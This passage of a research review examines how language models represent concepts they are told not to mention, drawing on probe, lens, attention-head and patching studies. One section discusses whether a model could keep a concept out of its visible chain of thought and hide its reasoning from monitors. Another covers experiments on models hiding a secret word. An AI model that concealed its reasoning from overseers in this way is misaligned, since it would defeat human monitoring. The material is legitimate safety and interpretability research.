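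The experiment did not establish that order of events. Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation more speculative than their others, because the words may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. People often describe trying not to think of something as a game one loses, so "don't think about the bridge" could evoke failure however well the model follows it. The base model, which has learned only from text, shows the words in a minority of trials, which would fit such an association. Assistant training might then have strengthened it without teaching the model to check its own state.

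These data aren't enough to distinguish between the explanations. If the words are a response to failed suppression, they should disappear when the concept stays out of the J-space, but it almost never stayed out. A better test would remove the concept's J-lens direction while the model copies under the same ban. If "damn" disappeared along with "bridge", it would probably be a response to the concept appearing. If it stayed, the instruction alone would be enough to produce it.

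The concept was nearly always present under the top-five rule, but this doesn't mean it was equally strong under "think" and "don't think". The rule is even more lenient than the top-one rule of the earlier experiment, and it could not distinguish the two instructions at all.

### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

An instruction could affect the J-lens readout by changing the model's representation of the text as a whole, or by putting a word into the J-space without changing the rest of the activation.

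Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a piece of JavaScript after the instruction "Imagine that the following code is written in Python." They measured how active "python" was in the J-lens at the code tokens. They also used a linear probe for Python, the difference between average activations on Python and non-Python code. Before applying the probe, they removed its J-space part, built from up to 25 J-lens directions, so that it measured only what lay outside the J-space. For comparison, they took the same measurements on real Python code.

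They did the same with present-tense sentences that the model was to imagine in the past tense, nouns it was to imagine as verbs, and lower-case words it was to imagine in capitals. Each of the four sets had 24 items.

| What the model was given | J-lens reading for the property's name | Probe without its J-space part |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to imagine the property | Typically rose by several standard deviations | Stayed within about one standard deviation |
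| Text that really had the property | Rose in some sets but not others | Rose by three to six standard deviations |

The probe and the J-lens can disagree in either direction. An instruction brought "python" into the J-space without making the probe register the JavaScript as Python. A sentence actually in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but the word "past" ranked far down the J-lens list.

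An instruction to suppress a concept may therefore have its main effect in a small part of the activation. A probe outside that part could show no change whether the instruction raised the concept, lowered it or did nothing. If so, an unchanged probe reading under "don't think" would be weak evidence that the concept stayed out of the J-space.

These results support only limited conclusions. The probe came from real Python, so it could miss imagined Python that the model represents along some other direction outside the J-space. The properties also belong to the text the model is reading, and the model needs to track the code's real language to predict what comes next. Copying a sentence about a painting does not similarly require it to hold its representation of aquariums fixed. All four sets used instructions to imagine something, so they did not test instructions to avoid it.

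### Why the two readouts disagree

The J-lens results seem less consistent with suppression than the concept-vector results, most of which show a forbidden concept near its no-mention level. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

The J-lens studies check whether the concept is strong anywhere in the sentence, while the concept-vector studies usually average its score over the sentence. Suppose that, in a copy of eleven tokens, the concept scores 10 at one token under "don't think" and 10 at eight tokens under "think", and zero elsewhere. The averages are 0.9 and 7.3, but the maximum is 10 in both cases. The benchmark by Kowalski and colleagues is even more likely to show suppression than an average is, because its Suppress score comes from the layer most favourable to suppression.

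The written descriptions of Gemma 3 27B's activations provide a partial test. Averaged over all tokens, the score under "don't think" was 2% of the score under "think". Using only the highest score in each sentence narrowed the gap, as expected, but the "don't think" score was still only 11% of the "think" score. An average J-lens score under a ban would be a more direct test, but Gurnee and colleagues do not report one.

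The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement between the J-lens and concept-vector readouts. The J-lens study compares a ban with a bare mention, which neither Lindsey's study nor the benchmark does. This can't be the whole explanation, because the readouts also disagree when the baseline is no mention. But the disagreement may be narrower than it looks. If a bare mention also left concept-vector scores near their no-mention level, both readouts would show that a ban has about the same effect as a mention. They would differ only in how readily they detect the trace left by a word in the prompt.

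**Phrasing** is the explanation that researchers have tested most directly. The replication on 14 open models tried the forceful ban and the hint of irrelevance from the J-lens study, and neither gave extra control. In the 40-concept study, the positive instruction was close to Lindsey's wording, yet the matching ban still left the concept in the J-space on nearly every trial. Phrasing alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the disagreement. However, the replication did not use the J-lens, so it can't show whether "ignore" would have lowered J-lens readings in those models.

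**The part of the activation being measured.** Only 6–7% of a typical concept vector's variance lies in the J-space. If an instruction adds an amount $a$ to the activation along the J-space part of a concept vector $v$ of length one, the projection onto the whole vector rises by only

$$\Delta(h \cdot v) = a\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25\,a.$$

A concept vector would thus register about a quarter of the change, which could make a weak trace hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between sentences. But the same reduction would apply to "think", which raised concept-vector readings by several standard deviations in many of the open models. The small overlap can explain a large gap between the two instructions only if "think" also changes the rest of the vector and "don't think" does not.

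The Python experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because a positive instruction there barely changed the output of the probe outside the J-space. However, that experiment used properties of the text rather than unrelated concepts. Scoring the copied tokens separately with the two parts of each concept vector would test the explanation directly, but Gurnee and colleagues do not report these scores.

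The J-lens copying results come from Claude models released after the nine that Lindsey tested, so the two studies have no Claude model in common. The other concept-vector results all come from open models. Newer Claude models might simply be worse at obeying "don't think", although neither study shows this.

The difference in scoring probably explains the largest share of the disagreement, because it would make the J-lens results look like weaker evidence of suppression even if both readouts measured the same thing. The evidence from Gemma suggests that scoring doesn't explain all of it. J-lenses already exist for dozens of open models, so researchers could settle much of the question by recording one model's activations under all five prompts and applying both readouts. If the readouts agreed when scored the same way, whether by average or maximum, the disagreement would have come from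 the scoring. If they still differed, the ban would be affecting the J-space differently from the rest of the activation.

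## Banning a word in a relevant answer

Most prohibitions in real prompts concern something the answer would naturally include, unlike a ban on mentioning aquariums while copying a sentence about a painting. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) shows how naturally forbidden words can come up, using 194 Italian cards from the party game Taboo. Each card gives a target word and a list of related words that the player describing it must avoid. Only 34% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions followed the rules when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, compared with 91% when it did.

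When the banned word is relevant to the answer, the ban has something to suppress. But the measurements are harder to interpret than in a copying test, because the model writes a different answer under each prompt, and the words of the answer affect any readout applied to it. Ramnauth and Scassellati's study of the white bear effect is the main attempt to examine a model's internals in this situation.

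### Seventeen concepts in five versions of each prompt

Ramnauth and Scassellati chose 17 concepts, including knives, passwords, self-harm and white bears, and wrote eight prompts for each in which the concept would be relevant, such as "Describe an arctic environment" for white bears. Each of the 136 prompts had five versions. One left the prompt unchanged, and the other four each added one instruction: a request to include the concept, a ban on mentioning it, an indirect ban that described it without naming it, or a ban on something unrelated. The researchers ran all 680 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and used a linear probe at every layer to score, from 0 to 1, how recoverable the concept was.

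They applied the probe in three ways: to the last token of the prompt, to the average over all its tokens, and to the target tokens, which name the concept. For each they looked for the layer where the ban raised the score furthest above the no-mention version:

| Tokens used | Layer | No mention | Indirect ban | Ban | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.604 | 0.667 | 0.366 |
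| All tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.664 | 0.792 | 0.761 |
| Target tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.556 | 0.883 | 0.873 |

The ban raised the score by 0.28 (0.7 standard deviations) at the last token, 0.63 (2.1) over all tokens and 0.81 (2.7) at the target tokens. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that a forbidden concept stays highly recoverable even when the model obeys the ban.

In all three rows the ban also scores higher than the request, consistent with the strong white bear prediction, but each row shows the layer most favourable to the ban. At the target tokens, the request scored higher at every reported layer from layer 8 onwards, by up to 0.07. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe the request as highest overall, followed by the ban and then no mention, with the ban much closer to the request than to no mention. They do not claim the strong effect.

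### The banned word is part of what the probe reads

These high scores may be weak evidence about suppression, because the probe reads the banned word itself along with the rest of the prompt. This problem is worst at the target tokens. The no-mention prompt has none, so its score there has to come from other words.

This explains the part of the gap that was already present at layer 0. Layer 0 is the vector that stands for a token before any layer of the network has acted on it, so it can't contain any effect of the instruction. The scores there were 0.802 for the ban, 0.802 for the request and 0.219 for no mention. The gap of 0.58 between the ban and no mention was about the same at layer 32, the last layer. Something in the early layers widened it to 0.81 at layer 4, but the gap between the request and no mention widened just as much, so the widening is not evidence of a reaction to the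 ban.

The comparison between the ban and the request is more informative because both prompts contain the name. The name follows "Do not mention" in the ban and "Include" in the request, and attention can carry information from those words to the name. The score at the name was lower in the ban than in the request by 0.07 at layer 12 and 0.02 at layer 32, which are small differences for scores of about 0.9. They show that "do not" hardly changes how the network represents the name itself, but not that the concept stays active while the model writes about the Arctic.

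Averaging over all tokens dilutes the name but does not remove it. Suppose a prompt has eleven tokens and two of them name the concept. Before the probe converts its result to a number between 0 and 1, let the other nine tokens score −2 each and the two name tokens 15 each. The probe is linear up to that point, so the average activation gets the average score:

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{9 \times (-2) + 2 \times 15}{11}\right) = \sigma(1.09) \approx 0.75.$$

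Without the name, the score would be $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$. In this invented case, two tokens raise the prompt's score from low to high, although nothing changes anywhere else.

The problem persists in deeper layers. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared a sentence with a paraphrase of it and with another sentence that shared most of its words but meant something different. They used Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, and represented each sentence by its average activation or by its last token. The sentence with the shared words was often the closer match. These errors became less common in later layers but never disappeared. "Include white bear" and "Do not mention white bear" likewise share a name but have opposite meanings.

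The last token is not part of the name, so its reading should be the cleanest of the three. The effect there was by far the smallest, and the request scored slightly below the prompt that didn't mention the bear. The wording of the prompts may explain this. "Do not mention white bear." ends with the name, whereas "Include white bear in the description." has three more words after it. By layer 3, attention has had few chances to bring in information from further back, so the last token may mostly reflect nearby tokens. The indirect ban fits this explanation, since it ends with a description of the bear and scored 0.604. A request that also ended with the name would test this explanation.

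### A ban that never names the concept

The indirect ban addresses the objection about repeated words because it doesn't name the concept. In the last layer, the white bear and the other target concepts still scored 0.668 under such bans, compared with 0.138 without any mention. A probe that recognised only the name could not produce this result.

The description is still in the prompt, however, and its words "white" and "arctic" could raise the score by themselves, because the probe was trained on sentences about white bears on ice. An easy check would be to train probes for the arctic fox and the beluga whale and apply them to the same prompts. If all three scores rose together, the white bear probe would be responding to the description. If its score rose much more than the others, the model would probably have identified the animal.

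Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the indirect test on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, averaging over all tokens. These are the average scores across layers:

| Model | No mention | Indirect ban | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| Mistral | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

The order is the same in all three models, and the indirect ban produces 65% to 80% of the rise that the request does. The effect is therefore not limited to Llama. But the replication uses the same design, in which the ban and the description always appear together, so testing more models can't separate their effects. The gap between the indirect ban and the request is also hard to interpret, because the request both asks for the concept and names it.

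In each model the rise was smaller in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. In Llama, it averaged 0.44 in the early third, 0.34 in the middle and 0.47 in the late third. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained probes to identify a token from its own activation. The token was easiest to identify in the first layers, hardest around the middle, and somewhat easier again later, before becoming harder at the end. This similarity suggests that the white bear probes respond partly to the words of the prompt, but it is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and different kinds of probe.

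A better experiment would probe the same text in every condition, which is the main advantage of the copying task. Researchers could place one description of the Arctic that leaves out bears after every version of the prompt, including one that mentions a white bear without asking for anything. They would then apply the probe only to the tokens of the description.

### Do the answers lean towards the banned concept?

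Ramnauth and Scassellati also had the model write its answers. They counted the answers that used any of a list of names for the concept, and computed how similar in meaning each answer was to the concept.

| Version of the prompt | Answers that name the concept | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Request | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Ban | 0% | 0.284 |
| Indirect ban | 0% | 0.282 |
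| Unrelated ban | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The model obeyed the bans. Explicit mentions fell to zero, from 48.3% of answers when the model was asked to include the concept. The fairer baseline is the 10% of answers that named the concept unprompted. The 48.3% is surprisingly low for a model asked to include the concept. Either the model often ignored the request or the list missed some ways of naming the concept. If the list was incomplete, it could also have missed a few mentions under the bans.

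Compared with no mention in the same contexts, the ban raised the answers' similarity to the concept by 0.012, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.021. Ramnauth and Scassellati call this semantic leakage. The request raised similarity by 0.120, ten times as much. The ban's effect size is $d = 0.23$, so the average difference is less than a quarter of the standard deviation across pairs of answers. If the differences follow a bell curve, the answer written under the ban is closer to the concept in about 59% of pairs. The leak is probably real on average, but it would be nearly useless for guessing the banned concept from a single answer.

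Comparison with the unrelated ban makes even the direction of the effect uncertain. Answers written under a ban on something like flowers were more similar to the white bear than answers written under a ban on the white bear, again by 0.012. It isn't clear why. Perhaps any added instruction makes the model write somewhat differently. If so, banning the concept reduced similarity relative to the general effect of a ban, and the leak appears only in comparison with a prompt that has no instruction.

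Explicit mentions also complicate the comparison. None of the answers under the ban name the concept, but about a tenth of those in the no-mention and unrelated-ban conditions do, which presumably raises their similarity. Comparing only answers that don't name the concept might therefore show a larger leak, but Ramnauth and Scassellati do not report such a comparison.

This kind of leak can also happen without a ban. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "semantic leakage" for the influence of irrelevant words in a prompt in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* GPT-4o, for example, completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". They compared 109 such prompts with versions that left out the irrelevant word, and counted how often including the word brought the model's text closer to the word's meaning. A rate of 50% would mean no leakage.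 Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is closely related to the model that Ramnauth and Scassellati used, scored between 69% and 82%, depending on the similarity measure.

These rates are higher than the roughly 59% implied for the ban. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, since Gonen and colleagues used short completions and picked words with strong associations. But the contrast doesn't support the idea that forbidding a concept makes it leak more than mentioning it does.

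### An active concept or a detour around it

If the leak is real, it could mean that the concept stays active and influences what the model writes, or that the model avoids the concept and writes about something closely related. When the prompt banned self-harm, one of the concepts with the strongest leak, the models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. Such answers are similar to the banned concept because they cover the closest acceptable topics. A person told to avoid the word "self-harm" in a leaflet on mental health might write the same text.

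Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, reduced this problem by letting the model write about anything. They gave each model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories and guessed which one had been written with a given secret, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The secret word never appeared in any story. The experiment also included a prompt that only mentions the word, which Ramnauth and Scassellati lack. It reads "Your word is" followed by the word.

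| Model | Bare mention | Don't reveal the word | Actively avoid its themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97–100% | 79% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97–100% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97–100% | 71% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 42% | 9% |

Telling the models "don't reveal" reduced the leak in four of the five, compared with only mentioning the word, though much of it remained in most of them. The instruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. When Sonnet 4.6 was told to keep "violin" secret, it described a slender stringed instrument with an amber glow.

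The last column matters most for interpreting similarity scores. A result far below 50% means that the guesser kept choosing the wrong story, because the story written to hide the word resembled the word less than an unrelated story did. When told to hide "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway. The word clearly influenced the story, but a measure like the one Ramnauth and Scassellati used would record low similarity. An average close to zero could result from strong influences in opposite directions, and a low score is not evidence that the concept was inactive.

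A high score doesn't show that the concept was active throughout. A secret word such as "lighthouse" might lead the model to set its story in a tower by the sea, and that setting alone would then be enough to prompt mentions of spiral stairs and a great lens. The concept could have faded after influencing the choice of setting. Only measuring the concept's activity as the model writes could distinguish these cases.

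The leak depends on how much choice the task leaves. Short jokes showed none, in part because some models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. The leak also depended on model size. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the probing study, leaked nothing detectable, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 84%. The 8B result fits the tiny effect that Ramnauth and Scassellati found, and the difference between the two models suggests that their leakage result may understate what larger models do. However, models in this study usually did their own guessing, and if the 8B model did too, it may have left hints that it was unable to read.

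The Taboo cards give some evidence that an instruction pushes a model away from more than the forbidden words. Candussio and colleagues also enforced the rules mechanically, by backing up and blocking a forbidden word whenever Gemma 3 4B started to use one. They had a language model guess the target from each description. The target was among its ten most likely guesses for 17% of the descriptions written with blocking and 11% of those written under instruction. With a second guesser, the rates were 9% and 4%. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instructed model becomes overly cautious and gives less information. Each difference is ten or eleven cards out of 194, so the results need replication, but they are in the same direction as those from the stories written to hide a secret.

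### Reasoning under a forbidden-word rule

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which developers hope to read to catch misbehaviour. A model that could keep a concept out of this text on request might also be able to hide what it was doing. In a 2026 pilot study, Pranjal Garg tested this ability with 150 questions from an existing benchmark, each with a forbidden word that a good answer would normally use. In one, the model has to reason through a chemistry question without the word "moles".

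Garg gave the questions to two open models, Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-OSS-120B, under three prompts: one with no rule, one that banned the word from the reasoning and one that told the model to use it repeatedly. To look beyond the word itself, Garg split each chain of thought into sentences and replaced the forbidden word and its close synonyms with a placeholder. A small separate model then turned each sentence into a vector $e$. The distance to the forbidden concept is

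$$\text{DFC} = 1 - \cos\big(e_{\text{sentence}},\; e_{\text{concept}}\big),$$

where $e_{\text{concept}}$ is the vector for a sentence such as "This is a concept of moles". A low DFC means that the sentence is close in meaning to the forbidden concept. The vectors come from the text, not from the reasoning model's own activations, so the DFC is a more refined check of the output and not a readout in the sense of a probe or a lens.

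The models almost always broke the rule. Nemotron used the forbidden word or a synonym in all 150 chains of thought, and GPT-OSS did so in 136. The violations typically began within the first 2% of the text, which is too early for a gradual drift towards the concept. The ban had almost no effect on the average distance, so by this measure it neither suppressed the concept nor made it more prominent. Differences between questions explained about 90% of the variation in DFC, and differences between the three prompts explained less than half a percent. Each question has its own forbidden word, which must account for some of the variation between questions but doesn't affect the result for the prompts.

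Garg draws the stronger conclusion that GPT-OSS avoided the word but not the thought in the 14 chains of thought where it obeyed the rule. The lowest DFC among these 14 was about 0.78, while sentences that do not engage with the concept average 0.89 to 0.90. But this compares a minimum with an average, and the lowest of many values is always below their average. If such sentences varied around 0.895 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of 50 would typically also be about 0.78. The average DFC of the 14 chains of thought was about 0.90, the same as for the comparison sentences.

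One result does resemble an ironic effect. The text around sentences that used the forbidden word was closest to the concept when the prompt had banned the word, even closer than when the prompt had asked for it. In the discussion of the study, a reader suggested instead that many of those sentences may be about the ban itself, as when a model writes that it needs another way to express the term. Garg agreed that sentences about the ban should be measured separately from the others.

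The most serious objection, also from a reader, is that the test is circular. The benchmark forbids words that are central to the question, so any correct reasoning will be close to the forbidden concept, however the model responds to the ban. Garg accepted that the evidence only partly overcomes this objection. In a control with irrelevant forbidden words, the DFC did not dip, which shows that the measure responds to particular concepts but does not explain why the reasoning comes close to them. Garg also argued that the two explanations need not be separated, because a monitor that analyzes meaning would catch the concept in either case. That is a fair answer for someone building a monitor, but it leaves open whether the ban made the concept less active, since a model solving a problem about moles has to represent the quantity in some form whether or not the word is banned.

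## How the instruction acts inside the network

A probe or a lens can show that a banned concept is still active, but not whether that activity helps the model obey, makes it more likely to use the word, or has no effect. To find out, researchers have to change one part of the network during a run and see whether the answer changes. Few studies of prohibitions include such tests, and much of the evidence about attention is only correlational.

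### How strongly the question calls for the word

Rana gives the most detailed account of how a ban succeeds or fails, based on tests of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts. Each prompt has one natural one-word answer, and Rana ran it with and without a ban on that answer. The prompts include idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, common-sense questions and surreal scenes.

Rana calls the probability of that answer without the ban its semantic pressure, $P_0$. If $P_1$ is the same word's probability under the ban, then $P_0 - P_1$ measures how far the ban suppressed it. With 16 sampled answers per prompt, the banned word appeared in 5% of answers when the pressure was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The fitted curve is

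$$p(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0),$$

which rises from 5% at zero pressure to 45% at full pressure. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve, so pressure predicts the average failure rate much better than it predicts any one failure.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* found a similar pattern with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. In the six open models, this happened more often when the model was more confident in its original answer. Scale doesn't remove the problem, since Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer about 40% of the time.

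To study individual failures, Rana looked at the answer the model gives when it always takes its most probable token. By this test, 624 prompts were failures and 1,876 were successes. Rana sorted the failures by what the ban had done to the word's probability:

| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 27% | 13% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less | 33% | 33% |
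| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 40% | 54% |

Rana calls the failures in the top row priming failures, because naming the word seems to have made it more prominent. The bottom row shows override failures, in which the ban worked but not strongly enough. Override failures are more common, so most failures are not backfires.

Bans in this model sometimes backfire on particular questions, but not on average. These priming failures are most typical at low pressure, where 62 of the 1,004 prompts failed and the ban raised the word's probability in those failures by an average of 0.41. This is partly due to the definition of failure, since a word that starts below 0.2 can seldom become the top answer unless its probability rises. Across all 1,004 prompts, decreases in the successes nearly cancel the increases in the failures, and the ban raised the probability by only about 0.01. At high pressure,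 the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.56, with a drop of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures.

### The last six layers

To see where the ban takes effect, Rana applied the logit lens at each of the model's 28 layers, at the position where the answer begins. The banned word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21, with or without the ban, and then rose steeply. Among high-pressure prompts, its final probability without the ban was 0.93 for those where the model obeyed the ban when it was added and 0.94 for those where the model failed. With the ban, the probability peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22 when the model obeyed, but kept rising to 0.86 when it failed.

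Even when the model obeys, the banned word's probability rises for several layers before it falls. But the split concerns a word the model is about to write, and the flat early curve doesn't show that the concept was inactive before layer 22, because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers.

Because the final residual stream is a sum, Rana could also divide the word's final score into contributions from each part of the network. In the last layer, for high-pressure prompts under the ban, the feed-forward network added 9.7 points to the word's score in successes and 12.4 in failures. Attention subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Most of the difference in that layer came from the feed-forward network. But this calculation doesn't test what caused the difference, because it doesn't change anything in the network. The feed-forward network's smaller contribution in successes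 may be a response to information that attention brought in earlier.

Activation patching tests the cause more directly. Rana reran 250 of the prompts containing the ban. In each run, Rana chose one layer and replaced the residual stream after it, at the answer position, with the vector from the run without the ban. If this raises the banned word's probability, the replaced vector was carrying some of the suppression.

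| Layer after which the vector was replaced | Largest change in the word's probability, successes | Largest change, failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| 20–23 | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| 24–25 | +0.07 | −0.15 |
| 26–27 | +0.38 | −0.14 |

The largest figure, +0.38 at layer 27, was guaranteed because no layers remain after that one. The replaced vector produces the answer the model gives without a ban, so the figure equals the average suppression in those prompts. Replacing the vector after layer 25 is more informative. It restored at most 0.07, less than a fifth of the total, so the last two layers must have rebuilt most of the suppression. They can do this because attention still has access to the ban in the prompt. Replacing only one layer's attention output changed the probability by no more than 0.10, so no single layer's attention accounts for the whole effect.

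In failures, replacing the vector after layer 24 lowered the word's probability as much as replacing it at the end, so whatever had raised the word was already present by that layer. This suggests that priming reaches the answer position earlier than suppression does. This result applies mainly to priming failures, because Rana chose similar numbers of failures from each level of pressure. In the full set, 438 of the 624 failures were at high pressure, where the ban usually lowered the word's probability.

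Late attention can work against a negation. Zhou and colleagues tested six open models on statements such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". Adding the negation moved the models' preferences in the right direction 95–98% of the time, but the models preferred the correct answer in only 45–58% of cases. They then blocked attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that a token could draw only on itself and the first token of the prompt. At the best layer for each model, accuracy rose to 64–69%. Some late attention heads had been promoting words that usually go with the negated one, such as "bird" after "fly". Because this was an intervention, it shows that late attention can undo a negation the model has already processed. Whether the same heads cause models to output banned words is untested.

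### Heads that raise the word and heads that lower it

Each layer has several dozen attention heads working in parallel, each with its own attention weights. Some heads can promote the banned word while others suppress it, and averaging over heads can hide this conflict. Mann and colleagues found signs of such a conflict while studying the effect of placing other text between a ban and the answer.

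Their dataset, ReboundBench, has 5,000 prompts that each contain a topic and a ban ("Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep."), plus distracting text. The distractor is either related text (about cows and pigs, for instance), grammatical filler with little content, or a restatement of what came before. The researchers measure rebound against the longest distractors, in bits, where each bit doubles the banned word's probability.

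Eight of the nine models showed clear rebound. Counting only positive values, rebound in Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 2.83 bits across the range of lengths with related text and 0.31 bits with repetition. On this measure, related text caused the strongest rebound in only five of the nine models, although Mann and colleagues conclude that it is the strongest cause. In BLOOM, repetition caused slightly more rebound than related text. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which showed almost no rebound and, after repetition, strong suppression. The researchers suggest that its training on synthetic data may be responsible, but they did not test this.

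The paper's summary also says that longer distractors intensify rebound, but its detailed results contradict this. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor, rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths. The banned word was therefore most probable soon after the ban. Merely mentioning the word could produce the same pattern, because models readily repeat recent words. The neutral prompts leave the word out, so comparing against them can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the mention. Several of the models, including the two with the largest average rebound, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM, were also not trained to follow instructions, so "do not" may have little effect on their output.

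The researchers disabled each of the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time, and measured the change in the banned word's score. Most heads made almost no difference, but 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The largest effects reached about 4 points, enough to multiply a word's odds by about 55. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to lower the word's score. The strongest suppressors were in layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17. Mann and colleagues describe this as early suppression that the middle layers partly reverse.

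Disabling these heads shows that they affect the banned word's probability in this model, but not that they respond to the ban. A head that copies recent words would raise the probability of "sheep" just as much after "My neighbour keeps sheep". Suppressing heads can also act without a ban in the prompt. Mann and colleagues cite one in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of words it would otherwise help repeat. Repeating the test on prompts that mention sheep without banning the word would show which heads respond to the prohibition.

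Mann and colleagues' results point to the middle layers, but Rana's place the decisive changes in the last layers. The two findings need not conflict, because Mann and colleagues disabled heads throughout the prompt, while Rana replaced vectors only at the answer position. A middle-layer head could change how the network represents the words of the ban, and the last layers could then use the result. However, the models and tasks also differ, so this is only one possible explanation.

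### Attention to the banned word

Ramnauth and Scassellati expected a ban to draw attention to the concept it names. In Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how much attention went to the concept's name under a ban and under a request to include the concept. But the name received less attention under the ban, an average of about 1.0% compared with 1.19% under the request. The difference is small but very consistent across the 129 pairs of prompts.

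Some heads instead attended more to the name under the ban. The clearest case was head 4 in layer 14, whose share of attention on the name rose by 6.8 percentage points. The ten heads with the largest increases were all in layers 8 to 15. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a few specialised heads may keep track of the forbidden concept.

Word order offers a simpler explanation for at least some of these heads, and it may also explain the probe scores at the last token. Because the ban ends with the name, a head that mostly attends to the last few tokens would give the name more weight in the ban, regardless of what the instruction means.

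Comparing the ban with a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, should show whether the attention is specific to the concept. The average difference was not reliable ($p = .55$), but there were only seven pairs, probably because a prompt that bans flowers seldom contains the white bear's name for a head to attend to. The 95% interval runs from 0.16 percentage points less attention to 0.36 more, against a baseline of about 1%. An increase of about a third or a smaller decrease is therefore hard to rule out, and the result is only weak evidence that the ban has no specific effect.

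Five heads attended significantly more to the name under the specific ban, with $p$-values between 0.004 and 0.016. Among 1,024 heads, about 16 would reach 0.016 by chance. Three of the five, including head 4 in layer 14, were also among the ten that attended more under the ban than under the request. These three are better candidates than the rest, but the second comparison does not independently confirm the first because both use the same readings under the ban.

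Even a real increase in attention might not affect whether the model obeys. Rana checked this at the point where the answer begins. The model gave the banned word more attention than the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern does not distinguish the two. The first version of Rana's paper lacked this comparison. For high-pressure prompts, the banned word also received nearly the same share of attention, roughly 1%, in failures and successes.

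Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A natural next step would be to disable head 4 in layer 14 when the prompt bans a word, requests it or only mentions it. The head lies in the range where Mann and colleagues found the strongest amplifiers in a closely related model, but a head that attends to a word may help either to repeat it or to suppress it, and only the effect on the output would show which.

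### Representing a concept in order to avoid it

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the strongest causal evidence that avoidance can depend on an active concept. Its experiment draws on psychology, where some researchers treat the ability to avoid a primed response as a sign of conscious processing, because people can give the primed response automatically.

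Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it. One describes a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They then asked the model to name either the country the sentence describes or a different one. The prompt never contains the word "France", which removes the largest confound in most studies of bans. They kept 63 items on which the model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 0.85 when asked to name it and at most 0.15 when asked to avoid it.

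They then removed the concept's J-lens direction from either the early workspace layers (38–54% of the way through the network) or the late ones (75–92%).

| Layers where "France" was removed | Asked to name the country | Asked to name a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Early workspace | Still names France | Says "France" about five times as often |
| Late workspace | Less likely to say "France" | Even less likely to say "France" |

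In the late layers, the representation behaves like a push towards saying the word, so removing it makes the word less likely whatever the task. In the early layers, the effect of removing it depends on the task, as the model can still name France but is much worse at avoiding France.

The researchers chose items on which the model rarely failed, so it may still succeed most of the time after a fivefold increase in failures (from 3% to 15%, for example). Almost any disturbance could raise such a low failure rate, so the researchers also made an equally large change along the direction of another concept from the same category, such as another country. Failures rose only slightly, so most of the effect is specific to the implied concept.

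Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses the early representation to suppress the word. A more general explanation is that avoiding France takes one more step than naming it. The model has to identify the country and then choose another, and removing "France" from the early layers may delay the first step until too few layers remain for the second. Researchers could test this by asking for the capital of the implied country, which also takes an extra step but involves no avoidance. If the same ablation impaired that task as much, the early representation would be part of multi-step reasoning in general rather than a mechanism specific to suppression.

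On either explanation, this model needs to represent France to reliably avoid saying the word. A concept that stays active under a ban therefore does not necessarily mean the ban has failed. Ramnauth and Scassellati could not determine from their probes whether a lingering concept helps the model obey, and this experiment shows that it can. A developer who tries to enforce a ban by deleting the concept from the network could therefore make violations more common if they choose the wrong layers.

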